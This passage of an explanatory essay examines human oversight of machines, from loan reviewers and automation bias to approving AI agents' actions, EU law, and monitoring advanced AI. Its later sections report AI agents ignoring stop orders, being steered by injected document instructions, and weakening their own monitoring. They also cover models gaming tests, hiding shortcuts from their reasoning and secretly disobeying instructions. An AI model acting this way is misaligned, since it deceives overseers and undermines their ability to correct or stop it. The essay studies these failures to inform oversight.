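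Bystanders would gain less. An owner with full control could switch off the recording light and install face recognition, and campaigners would have no company to pressure. Meta's light protects people because the wearer can't control it. That restriction conflicts with Mann's 2001 rule that the wearer can take over at any time, so one person's controllability can reduce another person's observability. HI has no rule for choosing between them.

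A compromise would be to wire the light into the camera's power supply, so that neither the owner nor the company could film without the light coming on, and let the owner decide where the pictures go. A determined owner could still open the glasses and cut the wire. A bystander who noticed the light would still have to persuade the wearer to stop, which is much easier when the wearer is a stranger at the next table than when it's a police officer.

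## Is a person who approves an AI system's decisions inside the loop?

Someone who applies for a loan or a welfare benefit usually can't stop the algorithm that assesses them or get an explanation from it. Companies and governments often promise instead that a human reviewer is "in the loop". By Baum and Laux's definition, a reviewer is in the loop if the process needs their approval, however little attention they give the decision. HI also requires the reviewer to be able to sense what the machine is doing, act on it and sense the result.

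Wilson and colleagues argue that decision systems have no return path. They call such uses of the phrase "humanwashing", by analogy with greenwashing, because the phrase makes a product look its best and leaves out the uncomfortable facts. They trace part of the confusion to everyday speech, where a colleague who keeps you in the loop sends you news and normally expects you to do nothing about it. In a control loop, the news leads to an action that changes the next piece of news.

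### A robot operator and a loan reviewer

Wilson and colleagues take their example of a real loop from the engineer Thomas Sheridan's work on robots. In direct teleoperation, a person steers each of the robot's movements. In supervisory control, the robot's computer runs its own loop from sensors to actuators, and Sheridan's diagram extends this loop through the human supervisor.

Mann's six signal paths offer a way to check whether decision systems have anything like this. The table applies them to two imaginary jobs, which the HI literature doesn't discuss. In one, a person on a ship supervises a robot as it inspects an underwater pipe. In the other, a bank employee approves or overrides an AI system's decisions about loans.

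| Signal path | Robot operator | Loan reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Surroundings to person | No, the pipe is out of sight | Weak, by telephoning the applicant |
| Person to surroundings | No, except through the robot | Weak, by telephoning the applicant |
| Surroundings to machine | Yes, cameras and a depth gauge | Yes, application forms and credit records |
| Machine to surroundings | Yes, propellers and a gripper | Yes, a loan or a letter of refusal |
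| Machine to person | Yes, live video and readings | Partly, a score and perhaps some reasons |
| Person to machine | Yes, instructions, manual control and a stop button | Partly, a decision on this one application |

The operator is in a feedback loop and the reviewer is not, even though the operator has only four of the six paths and the reviewer has at least a weak version of all six. An operator who tells the robot to turn left sees the pipe move across the screen and can correct the turn, while a reviewer who approves a loan moves on to the next file without seeing the result. Mann's diagram shows where signals run, but not whether the signals that reach a person carry the results of that person's actions.

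In the years after it makes its loans, the bank learns which borrowers repay, and it may use this information to retrain its system. The bank therefore has a slow feedback loop, and "no return path" is too strong a description of it, though the phrase does describe the reviewer's position if nobody passes the information on. The bank's loop also has a gap, because the bank never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid. A benefits office has a similar problem if it hears about wrongful refusals only from claimants who appeal.

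Calling the applicant can still be useful. HIIG, a German research institute that has studied lending, considers human judgement essential in ambiguous cases. A reviewer might learn, for example, that an applicant's income fell because of parental leave. That would improve this decision, but the reviewer wouldn't know how the previous hundred turned out.

### What an overseer needs

In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) take the purpose of oversight to be reducing risk, and they argue that an overseer is effective only if four conditions hold. The next table lists each condition with the closest requirement in HI and an invented example of a loan reviewer who doesn't meet it. The paper doesn't discuss HI.

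| Condition | Meaning | Closest HI requirement | A reviewer who falls short |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal power | Can change the system or its effects | Controllability | Overrides refusals, but the bank ignores the overrides |
| Epistemic access | Knows enough about the risk and how to reduce it | Observability | Sees a low score, but not the typing error behind it |
| Self-control | Can choose an action and carry it out | None | Is too tired to take in the 200th file |
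| Fitting intentions | Wants to reduce the risk | None | Wants the bonus for clearing files quickly |

Causal power matches controllability in Mann's 2001 sense, in which the person can take over at any time, but not in his 2016 sense of "being watched". Sterz and colleagues exclude "pseudo-options", such as a stop button that doesn't work. AI agents can leave their users with pseudo-options too. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, recounts how a safety researcher told an agent to "confirm before acting". The agent began deleting messages from her inbox anyway and didn't stop when she told it to.

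Epistemic access requires more than observability. The overseer has to know what each possible intervention would do and which result would be best, and this sometimes takes knowledge of social norms that no display contains. But the overseer needs to know only what the task requires, as with Vinod and colleagues' displays.

Mann had less need for the other two conditions. The wearer of his machine owns it and lives with the consequences, and so has good reasons to pay attention and want the right outcome. A reviewer, by contrast, spends all day on strangers' cases for an employer. Sterz and colleagues point out that overseeing a fleet of self-driving vehicles could be so dull that a normal person's mind would wander despite the best intentions.

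Intentions can also conflict. In one example, a manager must prevent unfair hiring and invite only the best candidates to interviews. If the only way to correct an unfair ranking is to invite people who look weaker on paper, the manager can't fully do both. Making reviewers explain their decisions may improve their attention, but a reviewer who has to file a report after each override, and nothing after each approval, has a good reason to approve.

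### Do reviewers catch the machine's mistakes?

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence shows it is wrong. A person with this bias may fail to act because the machine gave no warning, or may follow bad advice despite having evidence against it.

In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2021) examined 41 policy documents from around the world. Twenty restrict decisions that a machine makes alone, 14 emphasise human discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" human involvement. The last group generally expects people to understand the algorithm, to be free to disagree with it and to weigh all the relevant information. Green concluded that the vast majority of research shows people can't reliably do what these policies require.

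Some police officers have accepted wrong facial recognition matches that they were free to reject. Officers in London who used live facial recognition judged its matches to be correct three times as often as they actually were. Police in Detroit arrested a man because of a match that was clearly wrong.

American judges, by contrast, often disagree with algorithms that assess defendants before trial, frequently by detaining people the algorithm recommended releasing. They also tend to treat Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score. Telling judges to defer less to the algorithm would not help with either problem.

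Green also mentions a case in which review worked. Child-welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, use a tool that scores reports of possible abuse and neglect, and an evaluation found that they overrode many of its errors. They presumably knew things about the families that the score didn't reflect, which would have given them the epistemic access that the London officers lacked.

An experiment shows that reviewers can distrust an AI and still be influenced by its biases. For *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 professionals in Italy and Germany in 2023. Each chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs, for either a job or a loan. Some worked alone, some had advice from a "fair" AI, and some from a "generic" AI that took gender and nationality into account and strongly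 favoured men. The researchers told participants which AI they had and warned those with the generic one that relying on it could lead them to discriminate.

Participants were equally likely to follow either AI, and they didn't follow either very closely. Even when an AI graded one applicant well above the other, they picked that applicant only about 55% of the time. Most would have earned more by always following the advice. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore found algorithm aversion, a reluctance to take a machine's advice, rather than automation bias.

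The generic AI still influenced them. People working alone slightly favoured women, people with the fair AI treated men and women about equally, and people with the generic AI favoured men. The fair AI didn't remove bias about nationality. In its summary of the study, the EU Policy Lab (2025) concluded that human oversight alone isn't enough to prevent discrimination and may perpetuate it.

In follow-up interviews with 13 of the participants, people said they saw themselves as representing their employer and weren't willing to challenge its guidelines. They also complained that they never found out how their decisions, or the AI's, had turned out. The loan reviewer lacks the same feedback, which makes it very difficult to learn which of the machine's answers to distrust, even after 20 years on the job.

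### Approving what an agent does

AI agents often ask their users for permission before sending a message or deleting a file, so approval has become a routine part of many people's work. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the resulting "approval fatigue" among users of Claude Code, the company's agent for writing software. People who click "approve" all day eventually stop paying close attention to what they are approving.

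According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of these requests. A careful person would also approve 97% of requests if 97% were harmless, so the figure alone doesn't prove carelessness. A better test is to plant a request that nobody should approve.

Anthropic did this with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through a coding session, Anthropic replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command. 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands, however long the session.

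A human reviewer is most valuable for catching the mistakes a machine misses, but the testers did worse on those than on the ones the automated check caught. They rejected about 15% of the commands the check blocked, but only six of the 116 it let through, or about 5%. Using both would therefore have stopped 943 of the 1,053 commands, compared with 937 for the automated check alone.

Anthropic published these results to justify making the automated check the default, so it had an interest in the outcome. The testers had no projects of their own at risk, so real users might be more careful. On the other hand, the testers knew they were being evaluated, though not on what. The company's data from real use showed a similar pattern. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with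 2.4% of those with the automated check. Users weren't randomly assigned to the two modes, so some of this difference may come from the kinds of work they did.

People outside the software industry do better, though not well. Yan asked 113 of them to supervise an assistant through a simulated day of emails, travel and shopping. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions, such as reading private messages or buying a lounge pass, went beyond what the user had asked for. Participants who had to decide on every action spent about eight seconds on each decision and approved 40.3% of the unrequested actions.

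Some of those approvals were probably sensible. The unrequested action approved most often, by 88% of people, was calling the airport to confirm a flight, which was unlikely to do much harm. Excluding that action, the approval rate falls to 32%. But 35% let the assistant read their recent bank transactions, and the same share let it permanently delete an old work timesheet.

A second group in Yan's experiment wrote their own rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of action. The assistant still carried out 60% of the unrequested actions, even though the rules should have given participants more control. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, and when the assistant asked, they usually said yes. (Yan recruited some of this group separately, so the comparison isn't fully random.) People in every group reported feeling highly in control, but this feeling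 was evidently a poor guide to the unrequested actions the assistant was carrying out.

### Better questions, and fewer of them

Part of the problem is that people may not see what they are approving. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents mishandling files and finds that user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, users had allowed the agent to act without asking, often to avoid hundreds of requests per session. In 31, the request didn't reveal what would happen. For example, a user may approve a short command without knowing what is in the script it runs. These are all reports of failures, so they can't show how often review succeeds.

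*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) says that a human in the loop helps only "if the human can independently see into the loop". Independence matters because an agent that has made a mistake, or that an attacker has misled, may describe its own actions wrongly.

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a better view improves approval decisions. In one example, a user tells an agent to send an auditor only the summary totals from some invoices. Hidden instructions in a document lead the agent to copy the full invoices into a file, and several steps later it asks permission to send that file to the auditor. The auditor is an approved recipient and the file has an ordinary name, so the request looks harmless to anyone who doesn't know what the file contains.

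The researchers divided 80 volunteers among four displays. Each person judged six safe requests and six unsafe ones. The fullest display used a separate record of what the agent had actually done and summarised the combined effect of its steps, but did not show whether the request broke the user's rules.

| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
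| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 s |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 s |
| Details, the user's instructions and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 s |
| The same facts, with the relevant steps linked and summarised | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 s |

This is the best evidence here that Mann is right about observability. When people could see how a request related to the agent's earlier actions, they approved less than half as many unsafe requests. Most of the improvement came from giving them more facts. Organising the facts may have helped further, but the difference between the last two displays could be due to chance. Hossain and colleagues also found that the summary made no difference when a violation depended on links across several steps. People approved seven out of 30 such requests with either display.

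The fullest display would be hard to use all day, since 100 requests at 33 seconds each would take 55 minutes. Half of the requests in the experiment were unsafe, which is far more than normal. Suppose only 10 in every 1,000 were unsafe and people kept judging at the same rates. With the fullest display, they would stop about eight of the unsafe requests but also reject about 140 of the 990 safe ones. After rejecting so many safe requests for each unsafe one, most people would start approving requests much more readily.

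Users' behaviour with Claude Code suggests that an agent should ask people to approve larger decisions. Users reject only 3% of its requests for permission, but 39% of the plans it proposes before starting work. A rejected plan isn't necessarily dangerous, since the user may prefer another approach, but people clearly read the plans. A plan is also closer than a permission request to the instructions a robot operator gives in supervisory control.

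*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites data from Anthropic suggesting that experienced users let agents act without approval more often but also interrupt them more often. In Baum and Laux's terms, these users are moving from being a gate to holding a switch. This can be an improvement if they can tell when to use the switch.

But some users look at very little. In interviews for *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), people described approving actions and asking for repairs while checking only whether the finished program ran. They often did this deliberately when little was at stake, but sometimes they didn't notice they had stopped checking. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approval may come from habit, fatigue or deadlines rather than growing trust. An agent that learned from its user's past approvals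 could therefore treat the user's fatigue as a wish for less supervision.

### What European law requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems, including many used in hiring and lending, so that people can oversee them effectively. The European Commission's *Article 14* page lists five things overseers must be able to do. The next table applies them to the imaginary bank, with examples and difficulties.

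| What the overseer must be able to do | Example | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Understand the system's limits and monitor it | Know that it is unreliable for self-employed applicants | Somebody has to have tested it on them |
| Remain aware of automation bias | Remember that a confident refusal may be wrong | Awareness may not change the decision |
| Interpret the output correctly | Know whether a score of 70 means a 70% chance of repayment | A clear score can rest on a false income figure |
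| Disregard, override or reverse the output | Grant a loan that the system refused | People often override correct answers |
| Intervene or stop the system safely | Halt it when it starts refusing everybody from one town | Someone who sees one file at a time may miss the pattern |

The first three abilities mainly concern epistemic access, and the last two concern causal power. Article 14 therefore covers observability and controllability fairly well. It has little on self-control beyond the reference to automation bias, and it doesn't mention the overseer's intentions. A bank could give its reviewers all five abilities and still pay them by the number of files they close, which would give them a reason to rush their reviews.

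Awareness of automation bias is probably the weakest of the five. Gaudeul and colleagues told people that their AI could lead them to discriminate, but the AI still influenced them. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, argues that the Act puts too much of the duty on providers, although automation bias also depends on the circumstances in which people use a system, and that a duty to enable awareness is hard to enforce. A regulator can more easily check whether a manual contains a warning than whether a tired reviewer remembers it.

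For systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features, the law also requires at least two competent people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. If each of them independently caught half of the false matches, together they would catch 75%, but the second person would add nothing if both accepted the same false matches because they trusted the same machine. The law allows exceptions for policing and border control, although the police cases in Green's review are among the clearest reasons for the rule.

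None of this applies yet, because the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July, postponed it to allow for technical standards and national authorities that weren't ready. For the high-risk uses listed in Annex III, which according to the National Law Review include employment, credit assessment and law enforcement, the date moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI in products covered by their own EU safety laws, such as medical devices, it is 2 August 2028. Systems in use before these dates are generally exempt until their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

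Article 22 of an older law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), gives people the right, with some exceptions, not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Read literally, the word "solely" means a bank could escape the restriction by having somebody click "approve" on each decision.

Regulators have tried to close this loophole through official guidance. A European group of data protection authorities says human involvement must be more than "a token gesture", and the UK regulator says a decision doesn't escape Article 22 just because a person has "rubber-stamped" it. But Green found that none of the policies that call for meaningful involvement define it precisely. Wilson and colleagues add that people outside a company may learn very little about what its reviewers do.

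Autonomous weapons pose the same problem with lives at stake. Governments have long discussed them at UN meetings in Geneva, under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, and disagree about whether any rules should be legally binding. Rules that require a person to approve each attack would also need to specify how much that person must know and how much time they must be given to decide.

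### When approval mainly moves blame

Imagine that the bank gives each reviewer 240 files in an eight-hour day, which leaves two minutes per file. The reviewer sees a score, can override it with a written explanation, and never learns what happened afterwards. When a newspaper discovers that the system has been wrongly refusing loans, the bank replies that a trained employee approved every decision.

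Green considers this transfer of blame one of the two basic flaws of oversight policies, along with the lack of evidence that people can do the job. An agency can adopt an unreliable algorithm because a person will check it, and then blame that person when it fails, even though the people who chose the algorithm and set the workload had far more influence over the result.

The blame is usually unfair because, according to Sterz and colleagues, moral responsibility for an outcome depends on causal power, epistemic access and self-control. A reviewer with two minutes per file and no way to check the facts may lack at least one of these. In its reply, the bank assumes that the reviewer had the abilities that would have made the review effective.

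People who oversee a machine without a meaningful choice seem to notice that they lack one. *Don't blame me* (2026) reports that people who oversaw a drone in this way felt less knowledgeable, and less connected to its crash, than people who had a choice. They may be judging their situation accurately, but the feeling is bad for safety if it makes them less inclined to look for problems.

The applicant may also lose a legal right. If a court accepts the reviewer's click as human involvement, the decision is no longer "solely" automated and the applicant can't rely on Article 22. A review that catches nothing could then leave the applicant worse off than no review.

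The bank could test whether its reviewers control the system by planting files with known errors among the real ones, as Anthropic did with dangerous commands, and counting how many the reviewers correct. It should also count how many correct decisions they make wrong, since the experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues combined show that people can easily make a good system worse. If the results would be about the same with a program that approved everything, the reviewers aren't controlling the system.

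Even diligent reviewers could get a poor result. The bank could help by giving them more time, fewer and harder cases, the facts behind each score, and regular reports on how earlier loans turned out. Those reports would put the reviewers in a feedback loop, though a slow one. Some decisions would still be too fast or too obscure for any reviewer to improve.

Green proposes that before a government agency uses an algorithm for an important decision, it should have to justify the choice in writing and show evidence that any human oversight works. The public would then review this justification, and the agency could go ahead only with approval. Banks could meet the same standard of evidence. A bank whose reviewers fail the test should describe its decisions as automated, so that applicants at least keep the protection of Article 22.

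## Can people still sense and stop an advanced AI system?

A bank can help its loan reviewers by giving them more time and better facts. This may not be enough for people who oversee the most capable AI systems, because those systems produce much of the evidence about what they are doing. Mann designed HI for a computer that one person wears, and the HI literature doesn't discuss these systems. But HI's two links between person and machine suggest asking whether people can perceive what the AI is doing and whether it responds when they tell it to stop.

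*Human-Artificial Interaction in the Age of Agentic AI* (Borghoff, Bottoni and Pareschi, 2025) distinguishes "Centaurian" systems, in which a person and an AI merge into a single decision-maker, from multi-agent systems, in which they stay separate and coordinate. HI is Centaurian. An AI agent that works alone for hours and then reports back is part of a multi-agent system, so people shouldn't expect using it to feel like riding a bicycle. Overseeing it is more like supervising an underwater robot from a ship, but harder, because an AI agent, unlike an underwater pipe, may behave differently when someone inspects it.

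### What can people inspect?

Suppose a company asks an AI agent to repair a program that fails its tests. The agent can't find the fault, so it rewrites the tests to let the broken program pass. Researchers call it reward hacking or task gaming when a model takes a shortcut that scores well but isn't what anybody wanted. The company could look for the shortcut in four places.

| What people inspect | What it can show | What it can miss |
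|---|---|---|
| Outputs | The program now passes its tests | The agent changed the tests |
| Action log | The agent edited the test file | Why it did so |
| Written reasoning | The agent's stated reason for the edit | Anything it didn't write down |
| Internal activations | A pattern that often accompanies cheating | Kinds of cheating nobody has learned to recognise |

Outputs are the easiest to check. An engineer who reran the original tests would catch this shortcut, if the company had kept a copy the agent couldn't alter. But a model's outputs can depend on whether it expects anyone to check them. *why do models task game* reports that DeepSeek v4 Pro's beliefs about oversight and about how capable the grader is affect whether it games a task. A company that tests such a model under obvious supervision could see better behaviour than its customers will.

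Action logs help with this. Borghoff and colleagues describe a layered design in which people can observe software agents' actions as well as the results. A log would show that the agent had edited the test file, though programmers sometimes do this for good reason, such as when the test is wrong. Harm can also come from a series of steps that each look innocent, as with the agent that sent full invoices to an auditor.

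Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and this can reveal why an agent did something. For example, an agent might write that the tests are easier to change than the program. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues had one AI model read the reasoning of another, OpenAI's o3-mini, to look for reward hacking in programming tasks. They found that reading the reasoning can be far more effective than monitoring actions and outputs alone.

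A model's written reasoning may not fully describe the calculation behind an action. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, points out that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro has unusually strong control over its written reasoning. Nobody knew this when the model came out, because the benchmark that measures it didn't exist yet. A model with this ability could in principle leave out incriminating thoughts, though that doesn't mean Gemini 3.1 Pro does.

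Internal activations are the numbers a model calculates between receiving an input and producing an output. Researchers can compare activations from when a model cheated with those from when it didn't, and build a detector from the differences. Such a detector has the advantage of not relying on what the model writes, but one built from examples of a model editing tests may not recognise an agent that copies answers from a hidden file. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) considers such techniques better suited to developing an AI than to monitoring it in use.

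### A penalty on written reasoning

Google has described how training can damage one of these channels, the model's written reasoning. In one run, a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to that reasoning. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, give this run as an example of why Google doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

A simplified example shows how such a penalty can go wrong. Suppose an honest attempt at a task succeeds half the time and earns one point when it does. A shortcut always earns the point, but the grader takes it away if the model's reasoning mentions the shortcut. Honest attempts then average half a point, shortcuts that the reasoning mentions earn nothing, and unmentioned shortcuts earn a full point. Training strengthens whatever scores best, so the model learns to take shortcuts without mentioning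 them.

Cheng quotes results from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). During training, words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while features of its solutions that suggest a shortcut became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

The next table starts from 100 shortcuts and assumes that their number rose by the same 26% as the signs of them.

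| | Start of training | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| Shortcuts taken | 100 | 126 |
| Mentioned in the reasoning | 89 | 80 |
| Not mentioned | 11 | 46 |

On this assumption, silent shortcuts roughly quadrupled. Anyone who judged the model by counting suspicious words would have concluded that its behaviour had greatly improved, when it had probably become worse. The model still mentioned almost two-thirds of its shortcuts at the end, so its reasoning remained useful, but it was less reliable than before.

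Google has fairly good evidence that the penalty caused this. In a comparable run where the model's thoughts were no longer visible, the model mentioned hacking about as often at the end as at the beginning. The size of the effect and how far it generalises are less certain, because Google analysed a small run that wasn't part of any production model.

Leaving a model's reasoning unpunished may not be enough to keep it reliable. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* describes experiments in which openly available models learned to cheat. In some runs, the researchers added a common penalty that discourages a model from drifting too far from its earlier behaviour. The models still learned to cheat, but their reasoning described solving the problem properly. Dropping the penalty isn't a simple remedy, because models trained without it showed more signs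 of misalignment (bad behaviour beyond the original cheating).

In *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, Cawley (2026) reports that the newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. A fall in cheating is most convincing when testers find it by examining the models' work, for example by rerunning the original tests. If testers relied on the models' own descriptions, a fall could also mean that the models had stopped mentioning their cheating.

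In HI terms, a person's view of a machine can deteriorate while the display looks the same. Google's staff could read every word of the model's reasoning before and after training, so the model met Mann's 2001 standard of observability throughout, but the words became less informative about what the model did. Similarly, if a vibrating pad in Mann's radar clothing gradually stopped responding to certain people, the wearer would probably think nobody was there.

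### Where a control loop can fail

Barrett and colleagues examine the whole loop, using a method from safety engineering. STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes) treats safety as a control problem, meaning that an accident happens when nothing keeps a system within its safe limits, even if every part works as designed. STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis) is a procedure for finding out in advance how that could happen. Analysts list the losses they want to prevent and the dangerous states that could cause them. They then draw the control loop, identify unsafe control actions and look for reasons somebody might take them.

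The controller in this loop is whoever decides what to do. Its process model is its understanding of how the system works. For a human controller, that is what the person believes about the system. As in HI, the loop also has sensors and actuators, and delays can occur anywhere in it.

In their worked example, an intelligence agency has legal access to the chats of people it suspects of terrorism. An AI agent reads the chats and alerts human officers to bomb plots. Overseers check samples of both flagged and unflagged chats, and compare the agent's alerts with plots they hear about from other sources. If the agent performs poorly, they can update it, change the terms it looks for or take it out of service. The table gives one failure for each part of the loop.

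| Part of the loop | What goes wrong |
|---|---|
| Controller | The overseers miscalculate the agent's error rate and make the wrong change |
| Process model | They don't realise that plotters have adopted a new code, which the agent misses |
| Sensor | The agent predicts which chats they will sample and behaves well only on those |
| Actuator | The agent resists an update, so its behaviour doesn't change as they intended |
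| Delay | Testing and approval hold up an update, and plots go unnoticed in the meantime |

The overseers could also get the timing wrong in other ways, such as by putting a faulty agent back into service too soon.

Reading a sample of chats is a weak sensor even if the agent is honest. Suppose the agent has left 10,000 chats unflagged and five of them contain plots. Overseers who read 200 at random have only about a 10% chance of finding any of the five. For a 95% chance, they would need to read about 4,500. If the agent can predict the sample and avoids mistakes in it, reading the 200 chats will reveal no mistakes and leave the overseers overconfident.

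Random selection that the agent can't predict would deal with the second problem. The agency's other sources are even more useful, because a tip from an informant reaches the overseers without passing through the AI. Barrett and colleagues start from safety engineering, not HI, but the same reasoning supports preserving the two signal paths that connect a person directly to the surroundings, since a person who can learn about the world only through the machine can't easily discover that the machine is wrong.

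In HI, a cyclist also develops something like a process model through practice, which is partly why Mann wants a device to stay the same for years. AI companies often update their models, and Barrett and colleagues list these updates as one reason an overseer's understanding may become outdated. Someone who has supervised an agent for two years may have spent most of that time learning about versions that no longer exist.

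The analysis identifies ways control could fail but doesn't estimate how likely they are, and the intelligence agency it examines is hypothetical. It covers a simple loop with human controllers and an AI already in operation. Barrett and colleagues leave out groups of interacting AI agents, systems that improve themselves, and people who use AI to oversee other AI. They also consider it an open question whether the method would work for AI that far surpasses people.

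### Will it stop when somebody tells it to?

Barrett and colleagues quote the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, whose definition of loss of control is about people losing the ability to reliably "direct, modify, or shut down a model". Shutdown is the last resort, for when overseers can't direct or modify the model.

Microsoft AI's *Humanist AI Code of Conduct* (2026), published as a draft in September, ranks human control above a model's capability, autonomy and task completion. A model has to accept shutdown, and if it can't finish a task within the rules, it has to fail instead of working around them. The code applies to Microsoft's in-house AI, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Microsoft drafts code of conduct to keep its AI under human control* (2026).

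Revell (2026) reports in *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* that the 37-page draft should influence how Microsoft develops models from 2027 onwards. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training at the time of publication. The draft is therefore evidence of what Microsoft wants its models to do, but not of whether they will do it.

Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, made a related argument in October, The Next Web reported. He thinks companies should treat an advanced model like any powerful insider who might make a mistake or fall under someone else's influence, and that an authorised person should always be able to stop it in the middle of a task.

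The two approaches can fail in different ways. The code calls for a model to accept shutdown, so it depends partly on whether the model's training succeeded. Companies don't rely only on their employees' good character. If an accountant starts emptying the company's bank account, the bank can freeze it without the accountant's agreement. A stop control for an AI agent should likewise work from outside the agent, for example by cutting off its access to the company's systems. Ideally, a company would have both, since an agent that accepts shutdown has no reason to look for ways around the external control.

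Barrett and colleagues describe an AI that obeys a kill switch only when doing so doesn't interfere with its own goals. Until there is a conflict, it looks exactly like an AI that always obeys. If an AI accepts shutdown in all 100 tests, we can be 95% confident that it would refuse less than about 3% of the time under similar conditions. But the most important shutdown may come under very different conditions, such as when the AI is about to finish a long task that it has strong reasons to complete.

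They also describe a case in which an AI is right to disobey. The overseers tell the chat-monitoring agent to flag every message that contains a certain term. The agent predicts that this would overwhelm the human officers with false alarms, so it quietly ignores the instruction. When the overseers notice, they force it to comply, which makes the agency less likely to find a real plot.

This supports letting the agent object, but not letting it disobey in secret. If it had told the overseers how many false alarms to expect, they could have corrected their instruction. Its silence also left them with a false picture of how it worked, which would make their next instruction worse. Microsoft's rule that a model should fail a task openly has the same advantage as an open objection. But a model that stops for human input may sometimes be slower and less useful than one that correctly ignores a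 bad instruction.

Stopping an agent in the middle of a task can cause damage. If it is moving customer records between two databases, an immediate halt might leave some records in both and others in neither. The agent could work in small batches and finish or undo each one before starting the next, so that a person could stop it between batches without losing anything. As with any emergency stop, a fast agent can still do a lot of harm before anyone reacts.

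People also have to notice that something is wrong, and an agent can make that harder. In October, OpenAI described agents that had treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's monitoring of them.

Finally, people may know that they should stop a system and decide not to. Barrett and colleagues point out that a company may depend on an AI for revenue, and a hospital or power grid could become hard to run without one. Managers who staked their reputations on a system may be slow to admit that it is dangerous. An organisation that depends on an AI, as Mann came to depend on his apparatus to walk safely, can't turn it off without serious disruption unless it regularly practises working without it.

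### Could control run the other way?

Anthony Aguirre, a physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, thinks the problem gets much worse as AI becomes more capable. Aguirre calls this "control inversion", which Barrett and colleagues summarise as a situation in which the AI comes to control the people who are supposed to control it. Those people could keep their job titles and stop buttons but have very little influence over what happens.

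Part of the argument is that overseers can't respond to each event if an AI processes information and acts much faster than they do. They have to predict what it will do, and they fall further behind because a complex system is hard to predict. Suppose a company's agents do work each day that would take people 2,000 hours, and reviewing it takes people a tenth as long. One overseer with an eight-hour day can review 4% of it. If the agents become ten times as productive, that share falls to 0.4%.

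Complexity makes the other 96% hard to deal with. The overseer will probably ask for a summary, most likely from the AI itself. The AI then influences which problems the overseer hears about and which options seem reasonable. It may also have a model of the overseer, as Barrett and colleagues note, and so could predict which version of a plan the overseer will approve. In HI terms, the link that should let a person observe the machine becomes a way for the machine to steer the person, much as it did with the commercial chatbots.

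People can lose control of an AI even if it doesn't seize power. Barrett and colleagues distinguish active loss of control, in which an AI undermines its overseers, from passive loss of control, in which people stop meaningfully overseeing it. A person who approves an agent's requests without reading them may be moving toward passive loss of control.

Speed and complexity alone don't establish Aguirre's conclusion. A passenger can stop a train with the emergency brake without understanding its engine or matching its speed. Barrett and colleagues suggest a better comparison with a chief executive, who controls an organisation of thousands through layers of managers, each controlling a small part of the work. Those thousands collectively know and do far more than any one person could.

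They accept that the comparison has limits, because AI may differ from people in how fast it works, how hard it pursues an objective and how widely it can deceive. Another important difference is that employees have separate interests and often report one another's misconduct, whereas a thousand copies of one AI model may share the same fault. If the middle managers were copies too, the executive would have several layers of oversight but only one independent source of information.

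Control inversion is still a forecast. Google reports that some parts of its AI research are becoming automated, but that people remain involved and AI hasn't significantly accelerated the research process from end to end. However, "involved" could mean anything from directing the research to approving it unread, and Aguirre is concerned about that difference.

### How could people keep control?

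If one AI is too fast for people to follow, another AI could watch it. Baker and colleagues found that GPT-4o could monitor o3-mini, a stronger model. This matters because people overseeing a very capable AI may not have an equally capable one they trust. More recently, Anthropic's automated check on its programming agent stopped far more of the planted dangerous commands than human testers did.

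An AI monitor would reduce the amount people have to read, but they would still need time to investigate its alarms. Suppose agents take a million actions, 100 of them harmful. A monitor that catches 90% of the harmful actions and wrongly flags one safe action in 1,000 would raise about 1,090 alarms. At five minutes each, investigating them would take about 91 hours. Checking all the actions by hand would take almost 2,800 hours, even at ten seconds each.

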